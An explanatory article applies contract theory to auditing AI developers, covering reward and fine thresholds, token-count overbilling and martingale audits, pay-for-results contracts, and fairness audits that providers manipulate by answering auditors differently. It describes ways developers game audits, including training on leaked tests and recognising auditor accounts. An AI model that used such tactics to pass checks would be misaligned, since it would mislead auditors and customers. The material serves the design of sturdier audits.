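# Incentive constraints on AI developers that outside auditors can check

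## What makes a constraint checkable from outside

An incentive constraint is a rule, contract or payment scheme meant to make an AI developer's most profitable choice the one that society wants. The developer is the company that builds an AI system or serves it to customers. Economists and computer scientists have proposed many such constraints, which use prices, prizes, licences, fines or duties to publish, mostly to promote safety, fairness or honest reporting. All of them depend on an outside auditor being able to tell whether the developer complied, but the developer knows far more about its own system than the auditor does.

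Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies such bargains, developed in the 1970s through work on workers, insurance customers and company managers. Its basic results apply to AI developers with little change. They also quantify how good a check has to be before a reward or a fine can be based on it, which policy proposals often leave vague.

### Principals, agents and what stays hidden

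A principal wants something done, and an agent does it. The usual example is an employer and an employee, but *The theory of contracts*, by Hart and Holmstrom, also includes a regulator and the firms it controls. With AI, the agent is the developer, not the software called an "AI agent", and the principal may be a regulator, a customer or an insurer. The relationship is worth studying mainly because the two want different things and the principal can't see everything.

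The principal cannot see some of the developer's actions, a problem called hidden action. Suppose a developer promises six weeks of red-teaming before it releases a model. Red-teaming means paying people to try to make the model misbehave. Outsiders see the release and perhaps a summary, but not how hard the testers tried. Economists call the temptation to slack under these conditions moral hazard.

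Hidden information is a different problem. A developer may know from its internal tests that a model can help plan a cyberattack, and apply for a low-risk licence anyway. Economists call this adverse selection if the developer knew before it entered the scheme. A scheme that treats all applicants alike is most attractive to those with the most to hide. Hart and Holmstrom reserve the term for knowledge held before the contract and classify knowledge gained later as moral hazard. The timing matters for AI because a developer often learns what a model can do only after training has begun, when it has already made its commitments. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of data, the architecture, the training procedure and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as information that providers typically keep private. Trade-secret protection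 often stops a regulator from demanding any of this information.

A scheme is incentive-compatible if honesty or compliance is the agent's most profitable choice. Charging a developer for every safety incident it reports fails this test, because the developer pays least by reporting none. A small charge for reported incidents and a much larger one for incidents discovered some other way may pass, depending on how often unreported incidents are discovered.

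### Knowing a fact and proving it

Contract theorists distinguish observable facts, which the people involved can see, from verifiable facts, which someone can prove to a third party with the power to enforce the rule. If managers cut red-teaming short to meet a launch date, every tester on the team knows it. But if no document records the decision, a judge has no evidence for deciding whether a bonus for "thorough testing" was earned.

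Incomplete-contract theory starts from this difference. It studies agreements that leave out things that matter to both sides because nobody could enforce a clause about them. Critics objected that when both parties know a fact, a well-designed procedure of claims and challenges can often get them to reveal it, so the court doesn't have to observe it directly. Hart and Moore (1998), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, defended the theory against the charge that it lacked firm foundations. The dispute matters less for AI audits, because such a procedure needs a challenger who knows the truth, and an outside auditor usually doesn't. An employee who is willing to speak could be that challenger.

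Hart and Holmstrom's general model has the same limit. The agent's action, together with luck, produces both a payoff that the principal cares about and a verifiable outcome, but the payment can depend only on the verifiable outcome. In AI regulation, the payoff might be the absence of harm, while the verifiable outcome is a test score, a signed log or a count of chips. Hart and Holmstrom also complain that economists tend to treat a clause as either free or impossible to enforce, when the real cost lies somewhere between. The complaint applies to AI audits too, because an auditor with three months and inside access (to a developer's staff, records, internal models or training process) could verify a good deal about a training run that an auditor with a week of queries could not.

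### The pass-rate gap

Suppose that safety effort costs the developer an amount c, and that passing an audit earns it b, whether as prize money, a licence or extra sales. A developer that makes the effort passes with probability p. One that skips the effort passes with probability q, because tests are imperfect and some careless developers get lucky. On average, effort brings in pb − c and no effort brings in qb. The developer makes the effort only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

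b ≥ c / (p − q).

The pass-rate gap, p − q, is the chance that a compliant developer passes minus the chance that a non-compliant one does. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) derives the same rule for a team working on a joint project. The best payment to each member is that member's cost divided by how much their effort raises the chance of success, so someone whose work barely changes the outcome is expensive to motivate.

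If an effort costs $3 million and a compliant developer passes nine times in ten, the smallest reward that would motivate the effort depends on how often a developer passes without it.

| Pass rate without effort | Pass-rate gap | Smallest reward that works | Average payment to a compliant developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | $10 million | $9 million |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | $20 million | $18 million |
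| 0.85 | 0.05 | $60 million | $54 million |
| 0.90 | 0 | none | none |

Audit gaming causes the increase from 0.60 to 0.85. The term covers anything that improves the result of a check without improving what the check is meant to measure, such as training a model on leaked test questions. The reward then has to be six times as large, even though real safety work costs the same. The last column also shows that the funder pays for a poor test. Even in the best row, it spends $9 million on average to buy $3 million of effort, because it must reward passes generously and cannot take money back after a failure.

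Gaming also costs money, which lowers the required reward. If the developer has to spend $1 million to reach the 0.85 pass rate, honest effort costs only $2 million more than gaming, and the required reward falls from $60 million to $40 million. Measures that make gaming more expensive, such as test questions that the auditor keeps secret and replaces, also reduce what gaming achieves.

When the gap is zero, no payment is large enough to induce the honest choice. Dütting and colleagues give the general form of this result, which goes back to the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz. A principal cannot induce an action if the agent has a cheaper action, or a cheaper random mixture of actions, that produces the same distribution of outcomes. Any contract pays the same on average for both, so the agent does better by choosing the cheaper one.

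The gap can shrink for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is sampling noise. Singh and colleagues stress that an auditor sees a model's behaviour on a finite set of test cases, so a model judged non-compliant on one sample may well pass on another. Using more test cases fixes this. The second is that the developer has made its model behave well on everything resembling the test. The non-compliant system then produces the same outcomes as a compliant one on every such case, so the only remedy is to test it on different kinds of cases.

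The auditor also has to know both pass rates to set the reward, and the rate for non-compliant developers is hard to estimate because they do not volunteer for the experiment. If the assumed gap between the rates is 0.30, overestimating it by 0.05 raises the required reward from $10 million to $12 million. If the assumed gap is only 0.05, the same error eliminates the incentive.

### Fines, false alarms and empty pockets

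A penalty deters cheating if the fine times the probability of detection is at least the gain from cheating. If a developer saves $3 million by skipping the effort and the auditor catches 40 percent of those who skip it, a fine of $7.5 million is enough.

That assumes the auditor never fines an honest developer. Suppose one compliant developer in ten fails the audit by bad luck. Honest developers now risk the fine too, so the only deterrent is the extra risk from cheating, which is 40 percent minus 10 percent, or 30 percent. The fine has to rise to $10 million. These figures match the top row of the table because comparing two chances of failing is equivalent to comparing two chances of passing. If gaming cuts the detection rate to 15 percent, the fine has to be $60 million, and an honest developer can expect to pay an average of $6 million in undeserved fines on top of the $3 million it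 spends on safety. It might reasonably leave the market. Singh and colleagues build their whole analysis around avoiding this, requiring that a regulation keep non-compliant providers out without driving compliant ones away.

Limited liability, the rule that nobody can lose more than they have or more than the law allows, caps the fine. If the cap is $20 million and a developer gains $3 million by cheating, the check deters cheating only if it makes a fine at least 0.15 more probable for a developer that cheats than for one that complies. If an early launch is worth $500 million to the developer, even a perfect check won't deter it, because the fine is still at most $20 million. Hart and Holmstrom note that when punishment cannot go high enough, the principal has to pay extra for good outcomes, and the agent ends up with more than it would have needed to take the job.

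In theory, severe punishment for very bad outcomes can bring a contract close to the ideal, but this is a poor fit for a company that would go bankrupt long before paying for a catastrophe. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes an example from the economist James Mirrlees in which the outcome is the agent's effort plus normally distributed noise. The principal pays a fixed sum unless the outcome falls below some very low bar, and then punishes severely. An outcome far down in the tail is overwhelming evidence of slacking, so the principal can come as close as it likes to the ideal contract by lowering the bar and raising the punishment together. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. It requires unlimited punishments and an agent whose only choice is how hard to work.

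Some findings, such as a falsified training log, never or almost never occur in a compliant firm. A fine based on such a finding can be heavy because honest developers will rarely or never have to pay it. An auditor choosing between a noisy overall score and a narrow fact of this kind should seriously consider the narrow fact.

### Which reports to check

Auditing everything may cost more than the cheating it prevents. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out when an audit is worth its cost. In the simplest reading of the model, a firm borrows from an investor, and only the firm knows how its project turned out unless it pays for a verification, which reveals the result without error. The two agree in advance which results will trigger a verification and how much the firm will pay the investor in each case.

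The firm must owe the same payment for every result that isn't verified, because otherwise it would make whichever payment was lowest. Given this and some assumptions about costs and attitudes to risk, Townsend showed that the best contract requires verification only of low results. The firm pays a fixed sum when it does well, and submits to a costly examination when it does badly and wants to pay less. Ordinary debt and bankruptcy work this way, and much the same logic explains why insurers leave small losses uncovered and inspect larger claims.

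A borrower has a motive to claim it can't repay, so the investor checks that claim. An AI developer instead gains by reporting that its model is safe or falls below the threshold at which some duty begins, and it has little reason to invent bad news. The favorable reports are therefore the ones worth auditing. A regime that investigates only developers who admit to problems checks the wrong reports and gives developers a reason to admit to fewer problems.

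Townsend then showed that verifying reports at random can do better than following a fixed rule. In an example with two possible results, verifying the low report only some of the time saved money, and the threat of verification still kept the firm honest. If the contract could punish lying severely enough, checks could be as rare as one liked. If a firm would gain $3 million by cheating and the fine is $100 million, a perfect check on 3 percent of reports is enough. If each check catches only 40 percent of cheats, the rate has to be 7.5 percent.

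Low audit rates suit tax offices, which have millions of returns to draw from, better than they suit AI. If the leading developers together make twenty major releases a year, a 3 percent rate means about one audit every twenty months, and auditors who practise that rarely will not be good at it. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compare auditing regimes in nine high-risk industries and advise public AI safety institutes to build expertise by carrying out audits. This is a reason to audit more often than deterrence alone would require.

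### Which signals to count

The standard answer to what should affect an auditor's verdict is what economists call the informativeness principle. An additional signal improves a contract if and only if it carries some information about what the agent did beyond what the signals already used provide. Holmstrom set this out in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), and the legal economist Steven Shavell reached the same result that year.

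The reasoning runs through a ratio from statistics. Write f_H(x) for the probability of seeing outcome x when the agent makes the effort, and f_L(x) for its probability when the agent does not. In the version with two actions, the best payment s(x) to an agent who dislikes risk satisfies

1 / u′(s(x)) = λ + μ [1 − f_L(x) / f_H(x)],

where u′ is the value to the agent of one more dollar and λ and μ are positive constants. The outcome affects pay only through the ratio f_L/f_H. Outcomes that point towards slacking lower the payment, outcomes that point towards effort raise it, and stronger evidence moves it further. In the worked example above, a failed audit is four times as likely from a developer that skipped the effort as from one that made it (0.4 against 0.1). After gaming it is only one and a half times as likely, and an auditor should read correspondingly less into it.

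A noisy signal is still worth having, and so is a signal about luck. If every developer's score on a safety test jumps in the same month, the most likely explanation is that the questions leaked or the test got easier, and comparing each company with the others filters that out. Holmström warns in his lecture that such comparisons can damage cooperation among the people being compared, or lead them to collude. For example, developers that share safety findings would have a reason to stop.

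The principle also rules out some signals. In Holmström's example of burglary insurance, if good locks affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes, the insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and cover the rest of the loss, because the insurer learns nothing more about the locks from the size of the loss. A regulator considering fines scaled to the damage from an AI incident should first ask whether the developer's precautions affected the amount of damage. Often they will have, through monitoring or a quick shutdown, and then the fine should depend on the damage.

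### Effort moves to whatever pays

The informativeness principle comes from a model in which the agent has one task, but developers have many, and this changes the advice. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the narrow skills that the exams cover. In the paper's model, both sides are right about the mechanism, because attending to one task makes it harder to attend to the other, so rewarding one also draws attention away from the other.

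When an agent can shift time freely between two tasks, it will divide its time between them only if an extra hour earns the same on each. If one task cannot be measured, an extra hour on it earns nothing, so any reward for the measured task will lead the agent to spend no time on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on schedule but not how much care the builder takes, and a job done without any care is worthless. The best contract in the class they consider is a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind risk.

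Auditors can precisely measure a model's benchmark score for refusing dangerous requests, just as a client can check whether a builder finished on schedule. The model's behaviour over weeks of unsupervised work is harder to measure, like the builder's attention to detail. A large prize for the benchmark score would move staff towards improving it and away from work on that behaviour.

Deliberate gaming fits the same framework. In the lecture, Holmström describes a performance measure that adds together useful work and a second activity that only raises the measure. The more strongly the principal rewards the measure, the more of both it gets. At the American bank Wells Fargo, branch managers under daily sales targets opened accounts for customers without telling them. The accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties, in addition to harming its reputation.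 Holmström's other case, which is closer to AI safety, is the oil company BP. It pressed its exploration arm for measurable results before the spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and he thinks this was probably among the causes. Briefly delaying repairs to a backup system seems to carry almost no risk on any particular day, so people under pressure tend to postpone them.

The builder example is not enough to show that regulators should give up on rewards. The flat fee works there because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some decent work without extra pay. Many people at AI companies surely would, but the market also pays their companies for capability and speed, and a flat payment from the regulator does not change that incentive. When the desired activity is hard to measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest restricting the activity that competes with it. A minimum testing period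 before release does this by reducing what a company can earn by rushing, though it does not reward careful testing. An outside auditor can also check whether a company waited the required time much more easily than whether it tested carefully.

### Four questions for any constraint

Stein and colleagues split an AI audit into three steps: developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging it. They also describe the perennial problem of auditors needing information that the audited company controls. Combined with the conditions for rewards and fines, these points lead to four questions to ask about any incentive constraint on a developer.

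1. What quantity does it constrain? The quantity written into the rule is rarely the one that people care about, and effort will follow the one in the rule.

2. Who produces the evidence? A developer that runs the test, keeps the logs or picks the sample has a hand on the pass-rate gap. Even where it cannot forge a result, it may be able to withhold one, or to publish only the true results that flatter it.

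3. What would cheating gain? This is the figure that the fine times the detection rate has to match, and it includes the value of launching earlier as well as the money saved on safety work. A constraint that holds for a small product can fail for a large one with no change in the rule.

4. What can the auditor check without the developer's cooperation? Sometimes the answer is black-box access, the ability to send inputs to a system and read its outputs and nothing more, and even this may depend on an account that the developer can recognise and treat differently. Sometimes a third party holds a record, such as a customer's bill or a chip supplier's invoice, that the developer cannot rewrite.

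## Charging users by the token

The simplest bargain of this kind is between one developer and one customer, who pays for text that a language model generates on the developer's computers. Most companies that sell access to such models charge a fixed price per token, and customers trust them to count the tokens correctly. Nobody's safety depends on the count, but this is one of the few cases where the incentive problem has an exact solution, so it is a useful example of what a solution needs.

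A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes. It may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single letter. The model writes by choosing one token after another from a fixed vocabulary. Because the vocabulary contains both longer pieces and the shorter pieces that form them, several sequences of tokens can spell the same text.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, imagine a customer who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". But the developer reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", which doubles the bill without changing the text the customer sees.

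### Why over-reporting pays

The customer here is the principal and the developer is the agent. In the model of Artola Velasco and colleagues, the developer's profit on one answer is

U = r(t̃) − c_gen(t) − c_π(t),

where t is the sequence of tokens that the model generated, t̃ is the sequence that the developer reports, r is the price, c_gen is the cost of generating the answer and c_π is the cost of preparing the report. An honest report costs nothing to prepare. The generating cost depends only on the true sequence, so at a fixed price per token every extra token in the report is pure gain, less whatever it costs to invent. Competition adds to the temptation. A developer that cuts its price by 20 percent and reports 25 percent more tokens earns as much per answer as an honest rival, looks cheaper and takes the rival's customers.

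One defence is to make the developer disclose the probability that the model assigns to each token in its vocabulary at each step. Many services use top-p sampling, which draws the next token from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. A customer who could see the probabilities could reject any report containing a token that top-p sampling would have excluded. A dishonest developer would then want the longest split of the text that contains no such token.

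Finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that works in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof starts from a well-known puzzle, which asks for a route through a network that visits every point exactly once, and translates it into a question about tokens. Point number j gets a token made of j copies of the letter "a", and the model permits a token only if it has not appeared before and the network links its point to the previous one. The text is a string of 1 + 2 + … + n copies of "a", where n is the number of points, and the model generated it as a single long token. Without repeats, the shorter tokens can fill that length only if each appears once. A plausible split into more than one token therefore exists only if the network has such a route, so anyone who could always find the longest split could also solve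 the puzzle.

This protects customers less than it seems to, because a developer can overcharge with any split longer than the original. Artola Velasco and colleagues wrote a simple procedure that splits a few tokens, checks once whether the model could have produced the result, and reports the original tokens if it could not. They tested it on 600 prompts from a public chatbot site, using a small open model (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) set to give unusually varied answers. The procedure overcharged by up to 11.2 percent with p at 0.99, 1.8 percent at 0.95 and 0.28 percent at 0.90.

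The check uses about as much energy as generating six tokens. On a 250-token answer, a typical length in these experiments, an 11.2 percent overcharge is 28 tokens, so cheating is easily profitable. At p = 0.90 the overcharge is less than one token per answer, and only a developer whose price is many times its energy cost would gain. Disclosure combined with strict sampling therefore reduces the problem, but it assumes that the developer discloses the real probabilities, and a company with a secret model could invent those too.

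None of this shows that any company re-splits tokens to inflate its bills. Doing so would break its terms of service and risk its reputation. Artola Velasco and colleagues reply that carmakers falsified emissions data under much heavier regulation, and that many smaller AI services have little reputation to lose.

### Pricing by the character

The alternative is to choose an incentive-compatible price, meaning one under which the developer can never earn more by reporting a different split of the same text into tokens. An additive price assigns a price to each token in the vocabulary and charges the sum. If an additive price is incentive-compatible, it can depend only on the characters in the text.

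1. Two splits of the same text must cost the same. Suppose split B cost more than split A. Whenever the model generated A, the developer could report B. Its generating cost would stay the same and relabelling takes practically no computing, so it would earn more by lying.
2. The vocabulary includes every single character as a token, so one possible split of any text is letter by letter. By the first step, every other split must cost what this one costs.
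3. Because the price is additive, the letter-by-letter split costs the sum of the prices of its characters, and so does every other split.

The price of a text is therefore

r(t) = Σ count_σ(t) · r(σ),

which adds up, over all characters σ, the number of times σ appears multiplied by its price. The converse holds too, since a price that depends only on the text leaves nothing to gain from splitting it differently. If every character has the same price r_c, the bill is r_c times the length of the text. A flat price per token fails as soon as the vocabulary contains a token longer than one character, because "Dam" would cost one unit whole and three in pieces.

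Suppose a developer charges either $12 per million tokens or $3 per million characters, and sends out the answer "Damascus" a million times.

| Reported split | Tokens per answer | Bill by the token | Bill by the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam, ascus | 2 | $24 | $24 |
| Da, ma, s, cus | 4 | $48 | $24 |
| eight single letters | 8 | $96 | $24 |

The drawback is that the developer's costs still depend on how many tokens the model generates, but its revenue now depends on how many characters they contain. If a million tokens cost $6 to generate, the old price gave a steady margin of 50 percent. Under the new price, a million tokens of English at five characters per token bring in $15, a margin of 60 percent. A million tokens of a language that averages two characters per token bring in $6, which only covers the cost of generating them.

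Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest setting the price per character at r_c = r_o × tpc, where r_o is the old price per token and tpc is the average number of tokens per character across a sample of answers. At 0.25 tokens per character, a price of $12 for a given number of tokens becomes $3 for the same number of characters. The margin on any one answer is 1 − (c_o / r_c) × (tokens / characters), where c_o is the cost of generating a token. Averaged over answers like those in the sample, the margin is the same as before, 1 − c_o / r_o. Total profit may still change, because long answers count for more in the total than in the average.

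In their test with the same Llama model, the developer made money on 92.4 percent of answers if its old margin was 20 percent, and on 94.1 percent if it was 60 percent. It lost money mostly on answers with few characters per token, such as those in languages other than English. Russian and Chinese speakers would pay less than they do now. This would partly correct a disadvantage of token pricing, but a developer could respond by neglecting these users.

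For an auditor, the character price is close to ideal. The customer already holds the text and can count its characters without asking anybody.

### Auditing the token count

A developer that wants to keep charging by the token could submit to audits instead. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test for an auditor who can see the model's token probabilities, either because the model is open or because a regulator has demanded access.

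The auditor sends a prompt and receives an answer with its reported tokens. Using the probabilities, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would take, on average, to write exactly that text. The reported number minus this estimate is the evidence, E. An honest developer's reports fall above and below the estimate and average out to zero. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1 and updates after each answer:

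M_i = M_{i−1} × (1 + λE_i),

where λ is a small positive number that controls how strongly the score reacts. If the developer is honest, the score is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its present value. As long as λ is small enough to keep the score from going negative, the chance that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α. An auditor who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm therefore raises the alarm when the score passes 20.

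With λ at 0.07, the value for the Llama model, one extra token in every answer would raise the score by 7 percent per answer, and the score would pass 20 after 45 answers. With three extra tokens in every answer, it would pass 20 after 16. Real answers are noisier, but in simulations by Artola Velasco and colleagues, the test caught dishonest developers within about 70 answers. For each model, it raised no false alarms in 150 audits of an honest developer. The auditor can stop at any point without invalidating the guarantee, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test produces extra false alarms. The auditor can also use bills that customers saved before the audit was announced, so the developer cannot escape detection by switching to honest billing after the announcement.

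Against these forms of cheating, the pass-rate gap is close to 1, so a fine slightly larger than the gain would be enough to deter them. But the developer still supplies the reported tokens. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defeated three published audits of token counts that relied on the developer's evidence, including this one. Better statistics alone won't fix this, because the auditor needs a record that the developer cannot write by itself.

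*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auditing scheme for services in which an intermediary passes requests on to the developer. Both companies sign a record of each call, and either can give its copy to the auditor, who matches calls to charges one by one. The signatures establish only that a call took place, so the scheme relies on protected hardware or a cryptographic proof to verify the number of tokens in the call.

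Auditors can also compare records kept for different purposes. *Position* (2026) recommends a tax on tokens, under which a developer would gain by declaring fewer tokens to the tax authority than it bills to customers. The authority could collect a sample of customers' bills and look for the difference.

### What a character price leaves open

Customers can count only the characters they receive. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and Hoque and colleagues point out that commercial services bill for this reasoning while showing the customer at most a summary or part of it. Charging for the hidden text by the character would be as hard to verify as charging by the token. Charging only for visible text would remove the problem but give the developer a reason to skimp on reasoning.

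Charging by the character rewards long answers, just as charging by the token does. A developer can make its model wordier and still report every character correctly. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an audit that detects this padding with only black-box access. It relies on the observation that padded answers grow less when the customer asks for more length. The auditor asks 20 questions twice, once plainly and once with a request for a longer answer, and flags padding if the request has suspiciously little effect on at least two of them.

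On four open models, the audit raised an alarm 85.1 percent of the time, averaged over padding rates from 0 to 100 percent of answers. False alarms averaged below 2 percent but reached 7.3 percent for one model given an ordinary instruction to be helpful. Chen and colleagues then audited 15 live services and flagged seven. They don't treat this as proof of cheating, because they could not see how the services had set up their models.

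All four services offering an older model, GPT-4o mini, scored zero, and every alarm came from a service selling a newer one. Chen and colleagues set their threshold using open models, so it may produce false alarms for newer commercial models that are wordy by default. But some services selling the same newer models passed, so the model alone wouldn't explain the alarms. Forty calls to each service are too few to determine the cause.

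Neither way of pricing stops a developer from selling one model and serving a cheaper one. Chen and colleagues cite audits of commercial gateways, the intermediaries between customers and models, that found models swapped without notice and bills off by up to 62.8 percent. Customers have trouble spotting a swap because even a good model sometimes gives a bad answer. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Will Cai and colleagues tried many detection methods and concluded that substitution is hard to detect from the responses alone. Cryptographic proofs of which model ran could help, but the more familiar response among economists is to pay for results.

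### Paying for results

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, replace the price per token with a payment based on the customer's score for each answer, on a scale that both sides know in advance. For computer code the score can be a pass or fail on an automatic test, and for prose another language model can act as judge. The developer bears the cost of every token and gains nothing by inventing reasoning or splitting text into tokens differently. Padding doesn't raise the payment either, unless the judge gives padded answers higher scores. The developer may still be tempted to use a cheap model.

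The smallest reward that removes this temptation follows the familiar rule, with the extra cost of the better model in place of the cost of effort. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, use figures from a public leaderboard for repairing software. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61 percent of the tasks at a cost of $27.03 each, and the cheaper Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50 percent at $8.05. If these were the developer's own costs, the payment for each solved task would have to be at least

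($27.03 − $8.05) / (0.61 − 0.50) ≈ $173.

An honest developer would then receive about $105 per task, on average, for work that costs it $27. The payment is high because the pass-rate gap on a single task is only 0.11. Judging many tasks together would widen the gap.

The customer usually doesn't know what the developer's models cost to run, but Saig and colleagues show that an upper limit on the difference in cost between them is enough to design a contract. The cheapest contract that works for all costs within that limit bases payment on the result of the statistical test that best distinguishes the model the customer ordered from the cheaper ones. In an experiment with conversational answers judged by a model, the best simple payment scale had three levels: nothing for a poor answer, a fixed amount for an ordinary one and extra for an exceptional one.

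These contracts assume that both sides know how long the arrangement will last, but most customers of AI services can leave at any time. Velasevic and colleagues show that two natural contracts fail as a result. Suppose the customer pays for each success and leaves after the first, as someone who wants a single theorem proved might. The developer collects one payment whichever model it uses, so it compares only what a success costs with each model, however large the payment is. On the leaderboard figures, a success costs an average of $8.05 / 0.50, or about $16, with the cheaper model and $27.03 / 0.61, or about $44, with the better one.

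Under another contract, the customer pays a large sum only if every task succeeds, which minimises the expected payment when the number of tasks is fixed. But a customer who leaves at the first failure never pays, and the developer can foresee this and serve the cheap model.

Under their solution, the developer receives one fixed sum when the customer leaves, provided that the results so far are at least as likely under the better model as under the cheaper one. With the same figures, each solved task multiplies the likelihood ratio of the cheaper model to the better one by 0.50 / 0.61, or 0.82, and each failure multiplies it by 0.50 / 0.39, or 1.28. The developer is paid if the final ratio is at most 1, which takes at least six successes in ten tasks.

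The sum has to be large enough for every rule the customer might use to decide when to leave. For each rule, Velasevic and colleagues divide the developer's savings from cheating by the distance between the two models' results, which is the largest pass-rate gap that any test could achieve on those results. The required sum is the largest of these ratios.

The strict cutoff can leave an honest developer unpaid, because a customer who leaves after one failed task pays nothing, whichever model the developer used. Raising the cutoff from 1 to 1/α keeps the probability of this at or below α, no matter when the customer leaves, but requires a larger sum. The customer must also know how often each model succeeds. A customer who doesn't know this can instead hold the developer to a promised average score and keep a running tally that rises when scores fall short. This tally works like the one for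 token bills, and regulators could use betting-style tests like these as licences.

Scoring quality costs money, sometimes more than it is worth. In an example from Saig and colleagues' work on adaptive contracts, the better model costs 1 more to run than the cheap one and is worth 2 more to the customer, leaving a gain of 1 to share. But the only way to tell the models apart is an inspection that also costs 1, which uses up the whole gain. Their adaptive contracts reduce the expense by starting with a crude check, such as the length of the answer, and paying for a careful one only when the first result justifies it.

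The customer or an independent evaluator has to do the scoring, on tasks the developer cannot recognise as tests. Otherwise the developer could save its best model for the tests. The choice of comparison model also matters, because Velasevic and colleagues found that a contract designed to deter the use of one cheap model can fail to deter the use of another, even one that is both less accurate and more expensive. In their data on Claude models, a contract written against a single alternative deterred the use of all the others on the leaderboard.

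Performance contracts also require a customer with bargaining power. A large healthcare company might be able to negotiate one, but most customers today can only accept the developer's prices or go elsewhere.

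## Fairness rules tested by sending queries

Customers can score individual answers, but checking whether a model treats women as well as men requires comparing many decisions. Some laws now require outside audits. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) points to New York City's Local Law 144, which mandates bias audits of automated decision systems, and to the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act. The auditor often has only black-box access, so it sends the model descriptions of people and reads the decisions. Computer scientists have found that such an audit can often establish very little if the developer wants to cheat.

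### Measuring the gap

Suppose that 10,000 people, half of them men, apply to a lender that uses a model to decide who gets a loan. The model approves 3,000 of the 5,000 men and 2,250 of the 5,000 women. A common test, demographic parity, compares the two approval rates:

μ(h) = P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0).

Here h is the model, X is a randomly chosen applicant, h(X) = 1 means the model approves X, and A is 1 for men and 0 for women. The gap is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. If the rule allows a gap of at most 0.05 in either direction, this lender breaks it.

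The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses a ratio instead. Its "four-fifths rule" requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. The lender would fail this too, because 0.45 is only 75 percent of 0.60. When approval rates are low, a model can have a small parity gap and still fail the four-fifths rule. For example, a model that approves 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women has a gap of only 0.01, but it approves women at half the rate of men. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, describe a small parity gap as a stronger version of the four-fifths rule, which is incorrect in such cases.

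An auditor who asks about 250 random men and 250 random women will usually measure the lender's gap to within 0.09, and halving that error takes four times as many queries. If the lender is honest, sampling noise is the only difficulty. The test is also easy to run, because the auditor doesn't need to know who would have repaid. But a lender can pass by changing a few answers, whether or not the new answers make sense.

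### Doctoring the answers

An auditor usually has to announce itself, so the lender can answer the audit with one set of decisions and its customers with another. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how many answers it has to change. If the true gap in the audit sample is d, the tolerance is ε and the smaller group has n_min people, the number is at least

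(d − ε) × n_min.

The lender above has to change only 25 of its 500 answers to hide its excess, for instance by reporting approvals for 25 women whom the model rejects. In a balanced audit of 400 queries, it would have to change only two answers to hide an excess of 0.01.

Something similar has happened in practice. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, which lets outsiders search the advertisements on Meta's platforms. Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams. Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found, which cost less than checking advertisements systematically.

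### Changing the model after the audit

The lender could answer every question truthfully and replace its model the following week. Yan and Zhang introduced manipulation-proof auditing to study what the audit still guarantees in that case. Before the audit, the lender declares the class of models it uses, such as linear formulas or decision trees. The auditor asks its questions and records the answers. The lender may later switch to any model in the declared class, provided the new model gives the same answers to those questions. This assumption, called self-consistency, is plausible because the auditor can repeat its old questions.

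In learning theory, the version space is the set of models in the declared class that agree with every recorded answer. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if every model in the version space has a parity gap within ε of the auditor's estimate. The lender can then switch to any of these models without making the estimate wrong by more than ε.

For a simple class, this takes few questions. If the lender declares that it approves everyone whose income is above a single cut-off, the auditor can sort the 10,000 applicants by income, ask about the one in the middle, and repeat with the half that contains the cut-off. Each answer halves the remaining range, so 14 questions are enough. The answers determine the decisions on all 10,000 applicants, and the lender cannot change any decision without contradicting an answer or abandoning its declared class.

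For a general class of models, Yan and Zhang treat the audit as a game in which the auditor always picks the question whose least helpful answer leaves the fewest questions still to ask. No deterministic strategy needs fewer questions in the worst case, but they proved that even approximating the number of questions is computationally intractable. They therefore offer a practical alternative in which the auditor guesses a model, finds the models most and least favourable to men that fit the answers this guess would give, and asks about applicants on whom those two models disagree.

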